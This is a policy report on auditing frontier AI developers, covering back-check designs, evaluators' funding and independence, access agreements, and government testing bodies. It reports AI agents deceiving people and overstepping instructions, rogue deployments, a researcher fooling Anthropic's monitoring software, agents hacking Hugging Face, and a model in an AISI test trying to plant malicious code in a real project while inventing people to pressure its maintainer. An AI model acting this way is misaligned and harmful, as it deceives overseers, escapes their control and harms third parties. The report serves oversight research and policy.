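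Reported levels of PM10, a common kind of particulate pollution, rose by 35% as soon as cities got new monitors, and stayed higher. This is a natural experiment, since nobody assigned the installation dates at random, but real pollution is unlikely to have risen by a third in each city on the day its monitor was installed. Online searches for face masks and air filters also increased, which suggests that the old figures had led some people to protect themselves too little.

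Automatic monitoring works best when a machine can measure what matters. The nearest equivalent in AI is tracking computing power in an AAL-3 audit, which wouldn't reveal whether a hidden model was dangerous. People can also tamper with sensors, as environmental officials in Xi'an did in 2016 when they stuffed cotton yarn into air monitors to lower the readings.

### Would the results carry over to AI?

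Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other industries, although they believe auditors everywhere have similar conflicts of interest. The reform in Gujarat relied on five conditions, and frontier AI meets most of them poorly.

Auditors in Gujarat had to report quantities that another engineer with the same equipment could measure again. Parts of an AI audit can also be repeated. A second team can rerun a fixed set of questions on a saved copy of a model, or add up the computing time in a sample of logs. But when testers assess whether a model could help an amateur make a weapon, the answer they reach depends on how skilfully they question it and how long they keep trying, so two honest teams might disagree. The researchers in Gujarat could treat the back-check as the truth, but an AI oversight body would first have to find out how much competent, honest auditors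 differ, which it could do by paying several teams to test the same model without seeing one another's results.

Access and staff for back-checks are scarcer than money. Six AAL-2 audits would cost somewhat more than $6 million, so repeating a fifth of that work would add about $1.2 million. But a second team needs permission to see the same secrets, which creates another chance of a leak, and its members probably can't audit anyone else in the meantime.

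The small number of AI developers is a harder problem to solve. Suppose an auditor does two AI audits a year, and inspectors repeat each one with a 20% probability. The auditor then has a 64% chance of avoiding a back-check for a year and a 26% chance of avoiding one for three years. An auditor in Gujarat with ten plants made 30 visits a year, and at the same 20% rate would have had about a one in 800 chance of avoiding a back-check all year. The rate for AI therefore needs to be much higher, or inspectors need to repeat some part of every audit.

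The penalty for a dishonest AI audit must also be larger, because each client is worth much more to the auditor. In the earlier example, if one audit in five were back-checked, the penalty would have to exceed $25 million to deter leniency, even if every back-check exposed it.

It's also impossible to learn much from six developers by putting three under new rules and leaving three under the old ones, but a fund could run experiments within audits. It might tell auditors that a random half of their findings could get a back-check, then secretly recheck some from both halves to see whether the warning made the auditors more accurate. Six audits with 50 findings each would provide 300 findings to compare, though findings from the same auditor would tend to be similar.

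Random assignment also needs auditors who can replace one another. In Gujarat, more audit firms wanted to join the new system than the researchers needed, and any certified firm could take a sample of waste water. AI has a few dozen evaluators worldwide, and perhaps only a handful can run a serious test of biological risks. A lottery among three qualified teams would still stop the developer from choosing its auditor, but a new team might spend months learning how the company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where understanding a client takes a lot of effort. A longer assignment would give the auditor more time to become friendly with the company, so back-checks would matter more.

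The last condition is a regulator that can punish. The year before the experiment, Gujarat's board had ordered about 10% of the plants disconnected from their utilities at least once. An AI developer that fails a voluntary audit may be embarrassed and lose a few customers, but no regulator will cut off its electricity. Better incentives could still make AI auditors more truthful, because that depends mainly on how auditors are chosen, paid and checked. But an equivalent to the drop in pollution is much less likely in AI until someone can impose a penalty that a developer would go to great lengths to avoid.

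### What a back-check of an AI audit could look like

There is no standard method yet for back-checking an AI audit, but the Gujarat experiment suggests how one might work. The developer would keep an exact copy of the model that the auditor tested, along with its filters and settings. The auditor would give its test results, interview notes and lists of the records it examined to the oversight body. After the auditor filed its report, the oversight body would pick a few findings at random from every audit and send a second team to check them, ideally within weeks.

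| What the auditor reported | What the second team would do | What would count against the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| The model scored below a danger threshold in biology | Rerun a random sample of the questions on the saved copy | A difference too large to be chance |
| Experts couldn't get the model to help with a weapon | Try for the same number of hours, without seeing the earlier attempts | Success with a method that any competent tester would have tried |
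| Staff follow the policy for protecting model weights | Pick new samples of access logs and interview different staff | Clear violations in records the auditor claimed to have examined |
| Customers use the model that the auditor tested | Compare the saved copy with the developer's deployment records | A different model in use on the date of the audit |

The oversight body shouldn't treat every disagreement as misconduct. If a rerun of the same questions produces very different scores, the auditor should have to explain the difference. If the second team finds a dangerous capability through a clever new method, the original auditor may have done nothing wrong, and the discovery is more useful as a warning to other auditors than as evidence of misconduct. Basing much of an auditor's pay on agreement with the back-check, as the researchers did in Gujarat, would also be risky. AI auditors might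 then stick to simple tests that always give the same answer and avoid the difficult ones that matter most.

The second team should have no chance of winning the first team's clients. In Gujarat, the colleges that did the back-checks audited a different class of plants and could not take over the ones they were checking. A university laboratory or a government institute could do the back-checks for AI, as long as it didn't sell audits to developers.

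Oversight bodies could also plant problems for auditors to find. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by the economist David Rahman, in which an employer secretly changes something to see whether the monitor reports it. They considered back-checks a good substitute, because pollution already varies from day to day. Planting a fault may be easier in AI than in a factory. The oversight body could train an openly available model to have a harmless hidden ability, such as answering in a particular code after an unusual phrase, and ask auditors to find it. This would test their skill better than their honesty, since no client would be hoping for a clean report.

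## The record of evaluators outside government

Back-checks need a second qualified team, and for many tests of frontier AI even one is hard to find. METR, probably the best-known evaluator, has fewer than 50 full-time employees, according to CNBC (2026). It studies whether developers could lose control of AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves.

METR received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because donors may pay a commitment over several years. For scale, Anthropic's share of its planned investment with Accenture would average $200 million a year. In *The situation we are in*, Haggstrom quotes someone at METR who says that it and similar groups feel "woefully under-resourced" and are struggling to run all the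 assessments that companies and governments request. METR has to spend much of its money competing with AI companies for staff.

Among other evaluators, Apollo Research looks for signs that a model is secretly working against its developer. Transluce studies how models behave and how good developers' tests of that behaviour are, and SecureBio tests models on biology.

AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, is mainly trying to work out how audits should be done. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, launched it in January 2026, by which time it had raised $7.5 million. Its founding document was *Frontier AI Auditing*, which sets out four assurance levels. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot AVERI has since run with Google in which the developer can't see the evaluator's test questions. A developer that knew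 the questions could train its model to pass. Google's researchers expect the method to be most useful for cybersecurity tests and for tests by governments. It might let officials test a model on classified biology questions without showing them to its developer.

Vals AI is a for-profit firm that measures how well models do tasks from particular industries. It grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August, more than five times what AVERI had raised by its launch. Investors have a reason to prefer Vals, since businesses choosing a model will pay to know which one is best at their work. Tests of whether a model could escape its developer's control have no similar customer base.

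Evaluators also depend on developers for access. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on particular models since March 2023. Developers cooperated on 12 of them, all about models from OpenAI or Anthropic. For the other three, METR tested models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen without any company's involvement. Google and Meta don't appear on the list. METR's record is therefore most informative about the companies that were willing to be tested.

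### METR's independence

METR refuses money from AI companies, as well as donations made or directed by employees of frontier developers. It used to be less strict about employees. In an earlier appeal for funds, it was open to donations from those who weren't senior decision-makers, as long as they supplied less than half of its funding.

METR says its donors now include Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, Britain's AI Security Institute and people from the trading firm Jane Street. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. This variety makes METR less dependent on any one donor. But critics, including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, still question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, The Straits Times reports.

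Developers also give METR a lot of free access to their models. If a company withdrew this access, METR's research would become much more expensive, even if the company had never paid METR.

One sign of an evaluator's independence is whether it publishes unfavorable findings. METR's *Updates* lists five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports that METR published between October 2025 and November 2026. In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risks of using AI to automate AI research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model, which METR thought was too small and too badly framed to reveal much about the overall risk.

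Five months later Anthropic gave METR far more access, so the criticism doesn't seem to have ended their relationship. But this is only one case, and it involves the developer most eager for outside reviews. The criticism was also about a weak argument, not a dangerous model that Anthropic was about to release.

### How one funder divided $1.2 million

Founders Pledge, a charity that helps entrepreneurs give money away, made five grants related to frontier AI in the first half of 2026. Its report *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) presents the grants as responses to two problems. Regulators had the authority to test models but lacked the means (a gap in capacity), and governments could dismantle the institutions that use the tests (a gap in durability).

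| Recipient | Amount | Purpose | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI | $500,000 | Tests of whether models will manipulate people, for the European AI Office | Capacity |
| Apart Research | $200,000 | A six-month team doing similar tests for the same office | Capacity |
| EvalEval Coalition | $63,000 | A public dashboard of comparable test results | Capacity |
| Future Matters | $301,600 | Coordination among about 130 organisations | Durability |
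| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | $100,000 | Polling and press work to defend Britain's AI safety institutions | Durability |

About two-thirds of the money went to capacity. Founders Pledge chose manipulation partly because others were neglecting it. Google was the only major developer whose safety framework tracked it as a formal capability. Timing also mattered, because the European office needed usable tests before 2 August, when it was due to gain enforcement powers.

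FAR.AI found that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence, although it refused when asked directly for the same thing. Google then built its own manipulation tests and reduced Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. If Founders Pledge's account is right, a fairly cheap outside test led to changes in a major model, and most evaluators can't demonstrate that kind of effect.

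But some of this capacity may not last. When a six-month task force ends, its members can leave and take their experience with them, and the regulator still has to find its own staff. The smallest grant, to EvalEval, could be the most durable. EvalEval's standard format for recording testing conditions is already in use at CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre. Without such records, the same model can get different scores on the same test. A shared format would also make back-checks easier.

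The durability grants are harder to judge because nobody will be able to tell whether $100,000 of polling and press work protected Britain's institutions. Founders Pledge argues that defending those institutions costs far less than rebuilding them, which is surely true if the defence works.

### The Frontier Risk Report

METR once described its work with developers as informal pilots and said it had no formal promises of access. In May 2026 it published its first *Frontier Risk Report*, based on the deepest access an outside evaluator had yet had to several companies at once. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR use their most capable internal models and told METR how they were using them. METR assessed each company's position in February and March instead of waiting for a particular model to be released.

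METR mainly examined whether AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs by itself without any human's knowledge or permission. It concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small one, but couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running against a serious effort by the company to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

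METR's *Progress Report* (2026), written for its donors, describes how METR tested what agents could do, using six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own systems. Agents could finish some software projects that would take an expert weeks, as long as it was easy to check whether the result worked, but they were much worse at strategy and stealth.

METR collected incidents from public reports, the companies' private disclosures and its own tests to find out what agents might try to do. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their instructions in order to finish or appear to have finished. METR didn't know of any agents that had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power, except in artificial scenarios.

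Finally, METR asked whether anyone would catch a misbehaving agent. One of its researchers spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing such an agent, and disabled or fooled the monitoring software with modest effort. However, the software couldn't read the researcher's notes, and METR thinks it would have caught the researcher almost immediately if it had been able to. Current models have to do their difficult thinking in words that a monitor can read, so METR concluded that the same tricks would be very hard for a model.

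That conclusion is only as strong as the evidence that the model's written reasoning reflects what it is doing. METR ran some experiments on this and had information about the models' architecture, but it also relied on the companies' statements that they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible. If a company was wrong about its own training, its monitors could be reading a misleading account of the model's reasoning.

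METR also relied on the companies to disclose private incidents and describe their monitoring systems. A company can disclose only the incidents it has noticed, and Anthropic didn't notice its own models' break-ins for months. On Brundage and colleagues' proposed scale, the private incident records and the test inside Anthropic resemble parts of an AAL-2 audit, but the reliance on company statements is more typical of AAL-1.

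METR calls the report the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic AI risk so far. That may well be true, but no oversight body exists to check METR's work.

### Six days at OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI asked METR to help investigate. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit did the work. OpenAI initially allowed them two days at its offices and eventually allowed six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, but its account draws largely on the investigators' own writing.

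The team had so much material that it gave a lot of the analysis to AI agents, although it warned in its report that they had much worse judgement than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, later wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Chiodo's warning about burying auditors in documents seems to apply here, because OpenAI had been fairly generous with its records but three people couldn't read them all.

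### The autumn pledges

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for slower development of advanced AI. He promised to embed independent evaluators in the company, with access comparable to an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, soon promised the same.

At the end of the month, executives from Nvidia, Google, Meta, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* reports that the accord is one page long and voluntary, though President Trump called it "morally binding". It encourages each company to work with an outside "auditor or evaluator", so a company may be able to comply just by having somebody test a model. The signatories are essentially the six companies that made the December pledge, since xAI is now part of SpaceX.

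### The dismissals at OpenAI

Within days of the accord, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation.

OpenAI says an investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had mishandled sensitive information, and that some of the violations involved an outside evaluator. In a statement that Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* prints in full, the company says the breach went beyond what the researchers have described. It denies ever firing anyone for raising concerns.

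The researchers give a different account. Korbak says OpenAI told him he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote, in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing its ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni says OpenAI told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking trade secrets, which he denies. The researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety committees says he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

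OpenAI hasn't published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell who is right. Even if the company is right, the episode is bad for evaluators, because they need employees to tell them where to look, and Balesni says his former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties. Developers could reduce this fear by writing down what staff may tell an evaluator and promising not to punish anyone who follows those rules. METR has since asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, which would also help.

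### Who decides what evaluators publish

Amodei wrote in his essay that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". According to Reuters' sources in *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (The Indian Express), both companies were still privately seeking strict control over publication as late as 5 October. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports.

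The companies worry that evaluators will take secrets to a rival. One idea under discussion was to bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. That is a reasonable precaution for a large profession, but it would be hard to staff in a field this small. Placing six evaluators at each of the six companies that signed the accord would take 36 people, equivalent to most of METR's full-time staff.

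The agreements since July vary widely. The terms below come from CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Mother Jones and thezvi.

| Engagement | Team or length | What evaluators can see | What they can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July–August | Two people for three weeks | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | A broad summary. OpenAI could redact it, and the evaluators couldn't disclose the redactions on their own |
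| METR at Anthropic, announced in October | Six people | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, except customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Its findings, without a veto. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute publicly |
| SecureBio at Anthropic, announced in October | Review of one chapter of a risk report | Information for that review | What Anthropic approves |
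| Apollo at OpenAI, announced in November | Six people for four months | Agreed models, code and training data, and staff chosen by OpenAI | Two reports, with confidential evidence redacted |
| Transluce at OpenAI, announced in November | Six weeks | Selected models and tests, and approved staff | Nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |

METR has the best terms, and they are much better than those it accepted at OpenAI in the summer. METR has already published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research in October. The ban on seeing model architecture could still be a problem, because the *Frontier Risk Report* used information about architecture to argue that models have to reason in words. METR would have to get that information from Anthropic separately or take Anthropic's word for it.

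SecureBio's position is more worrying because it checks Anthropic's claims about chemical and biological weapons but can't publish a bad result if Anthropic objects. Anthropic puts evaluators in three tiers, and SecureBio is in the lowest, which needs the company's permission to publish. Anthropic says it may give SecureBio more rights after the current review.

An unusual rule limits what Apollo can publish from its interviews at OpenAI. If an engineer says that somebody switched off a monitor for a week, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how this limits Apollo's conclusions. The rule guards against gossip and misunderstandings, but it also makes it easy for OpenAI to weaken a true story that has left no written record. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed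 six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* explains that Apollo can suggest people to interview, but OpenAI chooses them. OpenAI has agreed not to withhold data simply because it is unfavourable.

OpenAI's other November agreement with METR covers misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledges that METR proposed something broader. Goodfire, which studies how models work internally, will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers find and fix problems. thezvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and notes a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

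OpenAI presents the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. They fall well short of what Altman promised, since the evaluators won't have an employee's freedom to read internal messages or talk to whoever they like. thezvi also points out that none of the evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. By this report's definition, the agreements mostly cover evaluations rather than external audits.

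### AEF-1

A common standard might stop developers from offering each evaluator different terms. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 is the closest thing to one, and it sets a rough minimum of 20 business days. The summer exercise at OpenAI ran from 21 July to 11 August, or 16 weekdays. The Hugging Face investigators had six days on site, though they could presumably do some of their work elsewhere. Apollo and Transluce will each have more than 20 days, so time is becoming less of a problem than the restrictions on interviews and publication.

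METR helped to develop AEF-1, according to METR's *Careers*. Evaluators know best what they need from a developer, so it makes sense for them to write the part of the standard that covers those needs. They are less suited to writing the rules on their own conflicts of interest, and Bak-Coleman's complaints about AEF-1 concern these rules. Funders could require the evaluators they support to publish their conflicts of interest and the terms of their contracts with developers.

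### Evaluators' own security

An evaluator with deep access is also an attractive target for attackers. In March 2026 a METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal server, behind a login page that AI had largely written. A flaw silently disabled the login check. An attacker found the server and obtained the key that METR used to query public models by asking one of the agents for it.

Over the next three weeks the attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits. METR was slow to notice because its own tests use models heavily. A developer had also supplied the credits for free, so no bill arrived and the key had no spending limit.

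In May, attackers who may have wanted access to frontier models probed METR's systems and tried to trick its staff into revealing passwords. METR learned of this from a tip. Around the same time, METR accidentally exposed a database that contained some sensitive output from private models. An independent security researcher found and reported the flaw. METR (2026) believes nobody took sensitive information in either incident, but regards both as near-misses. It has since hired a security lead and plans to add a full-time security engineer.

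Commercial testers have had problems too. ITPro has traced AI incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to "misconfigurations" by Irregular, a firm that tests models' hacking abilities.

These lapses give developers a fair reason to be careful about access. A grant for deeper evaluations should therefore include money for security staff, even though donors may prefer to fund research. Evaluators can avoid part of the cost by working on the developer's machines. At OpenAI in the summer, METR and Redwood used laptops that never left the building, so a thief could steal less from the evaluators. But the developer might be able to read notes kept on its machines, so the contract should forbid this.

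## The record of government institutes and regulators

Evaluators outside government mostly have to accept the terms developers offer. Governments can set terms by law, and their intelligence agencies know how attackers work. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models by agreement with developers, while the European Union's AI Office is a regulator and can fine them.

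| | AISI | CAISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | £66 million a year | Part of the Commerce Department's budget | Part of the European Commission's budget, plus a €9.08 million tender for contractors |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | A team within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | 145, including 38 on AI safety |
| Legal power over developers | None of its own | None of its own | Can demand information and access, order changes and impose fines |
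| Access to models | Agreements with developers | Agreements with developers | Developers' offers, or legal demands since August 2026 |
| Political weakness | Ministers could cut its budget | A president could change its job | EU budget disputes and pressure from Washington |

### How Britain built its institute

In June 2023 the British department responsible for AI policy employed one AI researcher. Eleven months later its new institute, AISI, had more than 30, according to the institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024). AISI now lists more than 100 technical staff and funding of £66 million a year, several times what METR received in contributions in 2024.

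The government designed AISI "like a startup in the government", and pay was an important part of the design. AISI's job advertisement *Software Engineer* lists most offers at between £65,000 and £145,000, outside the civil service's usual pay framework for digital staff. Each salary combines an ordinary base with a "technical allowance". At the top level, an allowance of £70,395 nearly doubles the £74,605 base. The institute also pays 28.97% of the base into a pension, worth almost £22,000 a year at that level.

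Other governments could copy this method without changing everyone's pay scale. AI companies can still pay much more, so AISI also advertises non-financial benefits, such as early access to several companies' models and freedom from pressure to ship a product. It considers applicants of any nationality, although they need security clearance. In 2024 it announced an office in San Francisco to recruit people who wouldn't move to London.

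AISI's leaders come from intelligence and industry. The interim director was the chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. The chief technology officer used to lead OpenAI's governance team and now also advises the prime minister. People with these backgrounds know what to ask a developer for and whom to call when the answer is unsatisfactory. But staff who might want to return to an AI company have a reason to stay on good terms with it. Bak-Coleman wants AEF-1 to cover this same conflict.

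The institute has priority access to public computing programmes worth more than £1.5 billion, over 20 times its annual budget, though it shares them with other researchers. It also gives away some of what it builds, including Inspect, its software for running evaluations, which other governments and some leading developers use. Few audit firms would pay to develop such a tool and then give it to their rivals.

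### What access by agreement has produced

At a summit in Britain in November 2023, leading developers agreed to work with governments on safety evaluations. *Our First Year*, by Ilott and Leung, reports that AISI evaluated 16 models in its first year. AISI has since gone well beyond asking models questions. Developers let it switch off their filters, and in July 2026 it described attacking the software that companies use to monitor their internal agents.

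AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). In September, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out more unauthorised attacks in simulations than earlier OpenAI models. An institute that feared losing access to companies' models might have withheld that finding.

Ilott and Leung say AISI can't publish all its results because they often contain sensitive material. They also say that its tests are not "government safety certificates" and that it never endorses a model as safe. This is sensible, since a few weeks of testing can't establish safety, but it means that AISI's work doesn't replace an audit. AISI mostly supplies evidence that governments can use to reach their own conclusions.

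AISI also has no legal right to any of this access. In November 2024 Ilott and Leung wrote that the government planned to put the institute on a statutory footing, which they called critical to its power and independence. In 2026 AISI still described itself as a research organisation inside a government department. It mentions "long-term resourcing commitments", but a new government could break those more easily than it could repeal a law.

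### The American order on cyber testing

CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute under President Biden. The Trump administration renamed it but kept the practice of testing models before release. CAISI's voluntary agreements with major developers focus on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm. Britain had also replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's name in February 2025. An institute that presents its work as national security may be easier for a new government to keep, though it may have less freedom to study other harms.

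On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order that gave much of the authority over cyber testing to the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign signals intelligence. The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several departments 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring how good AI models are at cyberattacks. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The Commerce Department, which contains CAISI, is only one of the bodies the agencies must consult.

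The same departments also had to design a voluntary scheme under which a developer can ask whether a model it is building is covered, then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and help choose those partners. The order rules out a compulsory licence or any other requirement to get permission before a release.

The 30-day maximum comes to about 21 working days, barely above AEF-1's rough minimum of 20, so even a developer that offers the full period leaves the government little room for delays. A draft in May would have allowed up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR Group (2026), a lobbying firm. The president had withdrawn an earlier version over worries that it would make American companies less competitive, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration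 with AI Developers* (2026).

The case for using the NSA is strong because it knows more than almost anyone about how attackers break into computers. AISI has made a similar argument for state evaluators in general, which can use secret information unavailable to private firms. But the government keeps the benchmark secret, so outsiders can't check whether it is good. The NSA also carries out cyberattacks and may want a powerful model for itself, which is a version of the political conflict that weakened the case for public auditors.

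Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) notes that the order also contains no specifics on safety testing. The order provides no new money for testing and makes everything in it subject to the funds that Congress has approved. It requires the government to expand a hiring scheme for cybersecurity specialists, and those recruits might help with the tests. However, the order covers only cyber capabilities, so CAISI's agreements remain the main federal arrangement for testing biological risks.

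### Europe's powers and its staff

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, access models to evaluate them, and require a company to reduce a risk. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026). For Anthropic, 3% of annualized third-quarter revenue would be about $2 billion, and few auditors or voluntary institutes have ever been able to threaten a client with a penalty that large.

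But a large fine deters little if anyone is unlikely to discover the violation, and the AI Office has few people to look for one. In July it had 145 staff, including 34 in its regulation and compliance team and 38 in its AI safety team, according to a Commission official cited in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). If the safety team only watched the six companies that made the December pledge, it would have about six people for each, which is how many METR has at Anthropic alone.

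The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, but they depend on the EU's 2027 budget. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (2026) describes about 40 new contract positions for the two teams, which would bring them to roughly 110 people. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that Pour Demain, a think tank, recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose AI by 2030. Stein and colleagues roughly estimated that a jurisdiction of this size would need hundreds of people. The AI Office is well below all of these targets, though none of them rests on much evidence.

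A scientific panel of sixty independent experts advises the office, and Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, is its lead scientific adviser. The office has also opened a secure channel for whistleblowers who work with AI companies, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Given the dismissals at OpenAI, such a channel may be more useful than a few extra inspectors.

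National authorities have to enforce many of the rules for products that other companies build on frontier models. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to designate these authorities. A year later, the Commission was still saying that effective enforcement would depend on member states properly designating them and giving them enough resources.

### Hiring outside contractors

The AI Office has bought some of the expertise it lacks. In 2025 it prepared a €9.08 million tender in six lots, five of which covered the risks of weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation and broader effects on society. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*, the work includes holding workshops to model the risks and developing evaluations.

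The nonprofit FAR.AI leads the group that won the lot on weapons. It will supply benchmarks, assessments of frontier models, and descriptions of how attacks might happen, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*. The consulting firm Technopolis Group is working on the lot about effects on society, according to its *AI safety project work the European Commission's AI Office* (2026). Donors have also contributed money, including the Founders Pledge grants for tests of manipulation.

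Hiring a contractor was probably the fastest way to get usable tests before August. A contractor can assemble a team of biologists in months, while the Commission has to advertise posts and wait for a budget. But the office still needs staff who can judge the quality of the contractor's work.

Contractors also bring other relationships to their work. SecureBio (2026) belongs to FAR.AI's group and had earlier won a contract from CAISI to develop biological tests. The small nonprofit therefore helps two governments judge biological risk while depending on OpenAI and Anthropic for access. SaferAI, another member of the group, helped organise an open letter urging the Commission to use its new powers boldly.

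Neither fact suggests that the work is biased. The AI Office could still have a company's model assessed by a group that doesn't rely on that company.

### Four months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Some covered safety, security, outside evaluations and how companies monitor models already on the market. Others went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published a proper summary of their training data and hadn't taken part in informal talks, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026). If the answers are inadequate, the office can evaluate a model itself.

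Hacking incidents involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI agents have been a harder test for the Commission. Both companies told it about the incidents before telling the public, officials said in Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). But on 6 November the Commission sent them more questions, including how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She also said the companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

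A legal duty to report incidents can't solve that last problem. Somebody has to examine the logs.

Bloomberg's sources say the Commission plans formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them in December or January, according to Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The law has exemptions for research, so the companies might argue that it doesn't cover accidents during internal tests, but the sources think the Commission could treat such accidents as failures to assess risk.

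An investigation could also anger the US government. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". The AI Act is harder to undo than an executive order or a minister's budget decision, but the Commission can still be slow to use its powers under the act. The EU has already postponed another part of the act, its rules for standalone high-risk systems, until December 2027.

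### When a government test went wrong

In July 2026, AISI was testing several models on a cybersecurity challenge in a simulated network. One of them, Anthropic's Mythos 5, went beyond the simulation's intended scope and tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented people to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs, and investigators found no evidence of real-world harm.

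AISI had given the models internet access on purpose, because a human attacker would have it, so the models hadn't broken out of anything. It had also switched off the developers' filters to test the models' full capabilities. General security monitoring flagged unusual traffic, and staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier. AISI had no system for monitoring this evaluation while it ran.

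AISI had good reason to know of the danger, because a week before the alert it had published a finding that models cheated in all of its cyber evaluations. It admits that it once judged open internet access to be an acceptable risk and didn't revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved. In some runs, it had also made the task harder by mistake, which led the agent to believe there was no legitimate way to finish.

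The institute is now adding tighter network controls, real-time monitoring that can block an action, and checks that each task has a legitimate solution. It is also reviewing old evaluations for similar behaviour that nobody noticed. By October it had changed some of its security systems and said more work remained. None of this produces a test result, so a funder who pays for each evaluation could easily leave it out of the budget. Safer tests may also be less realistic. A model without internet access might fail at a task it could do outside the test, and the evaluator would report a false negative.

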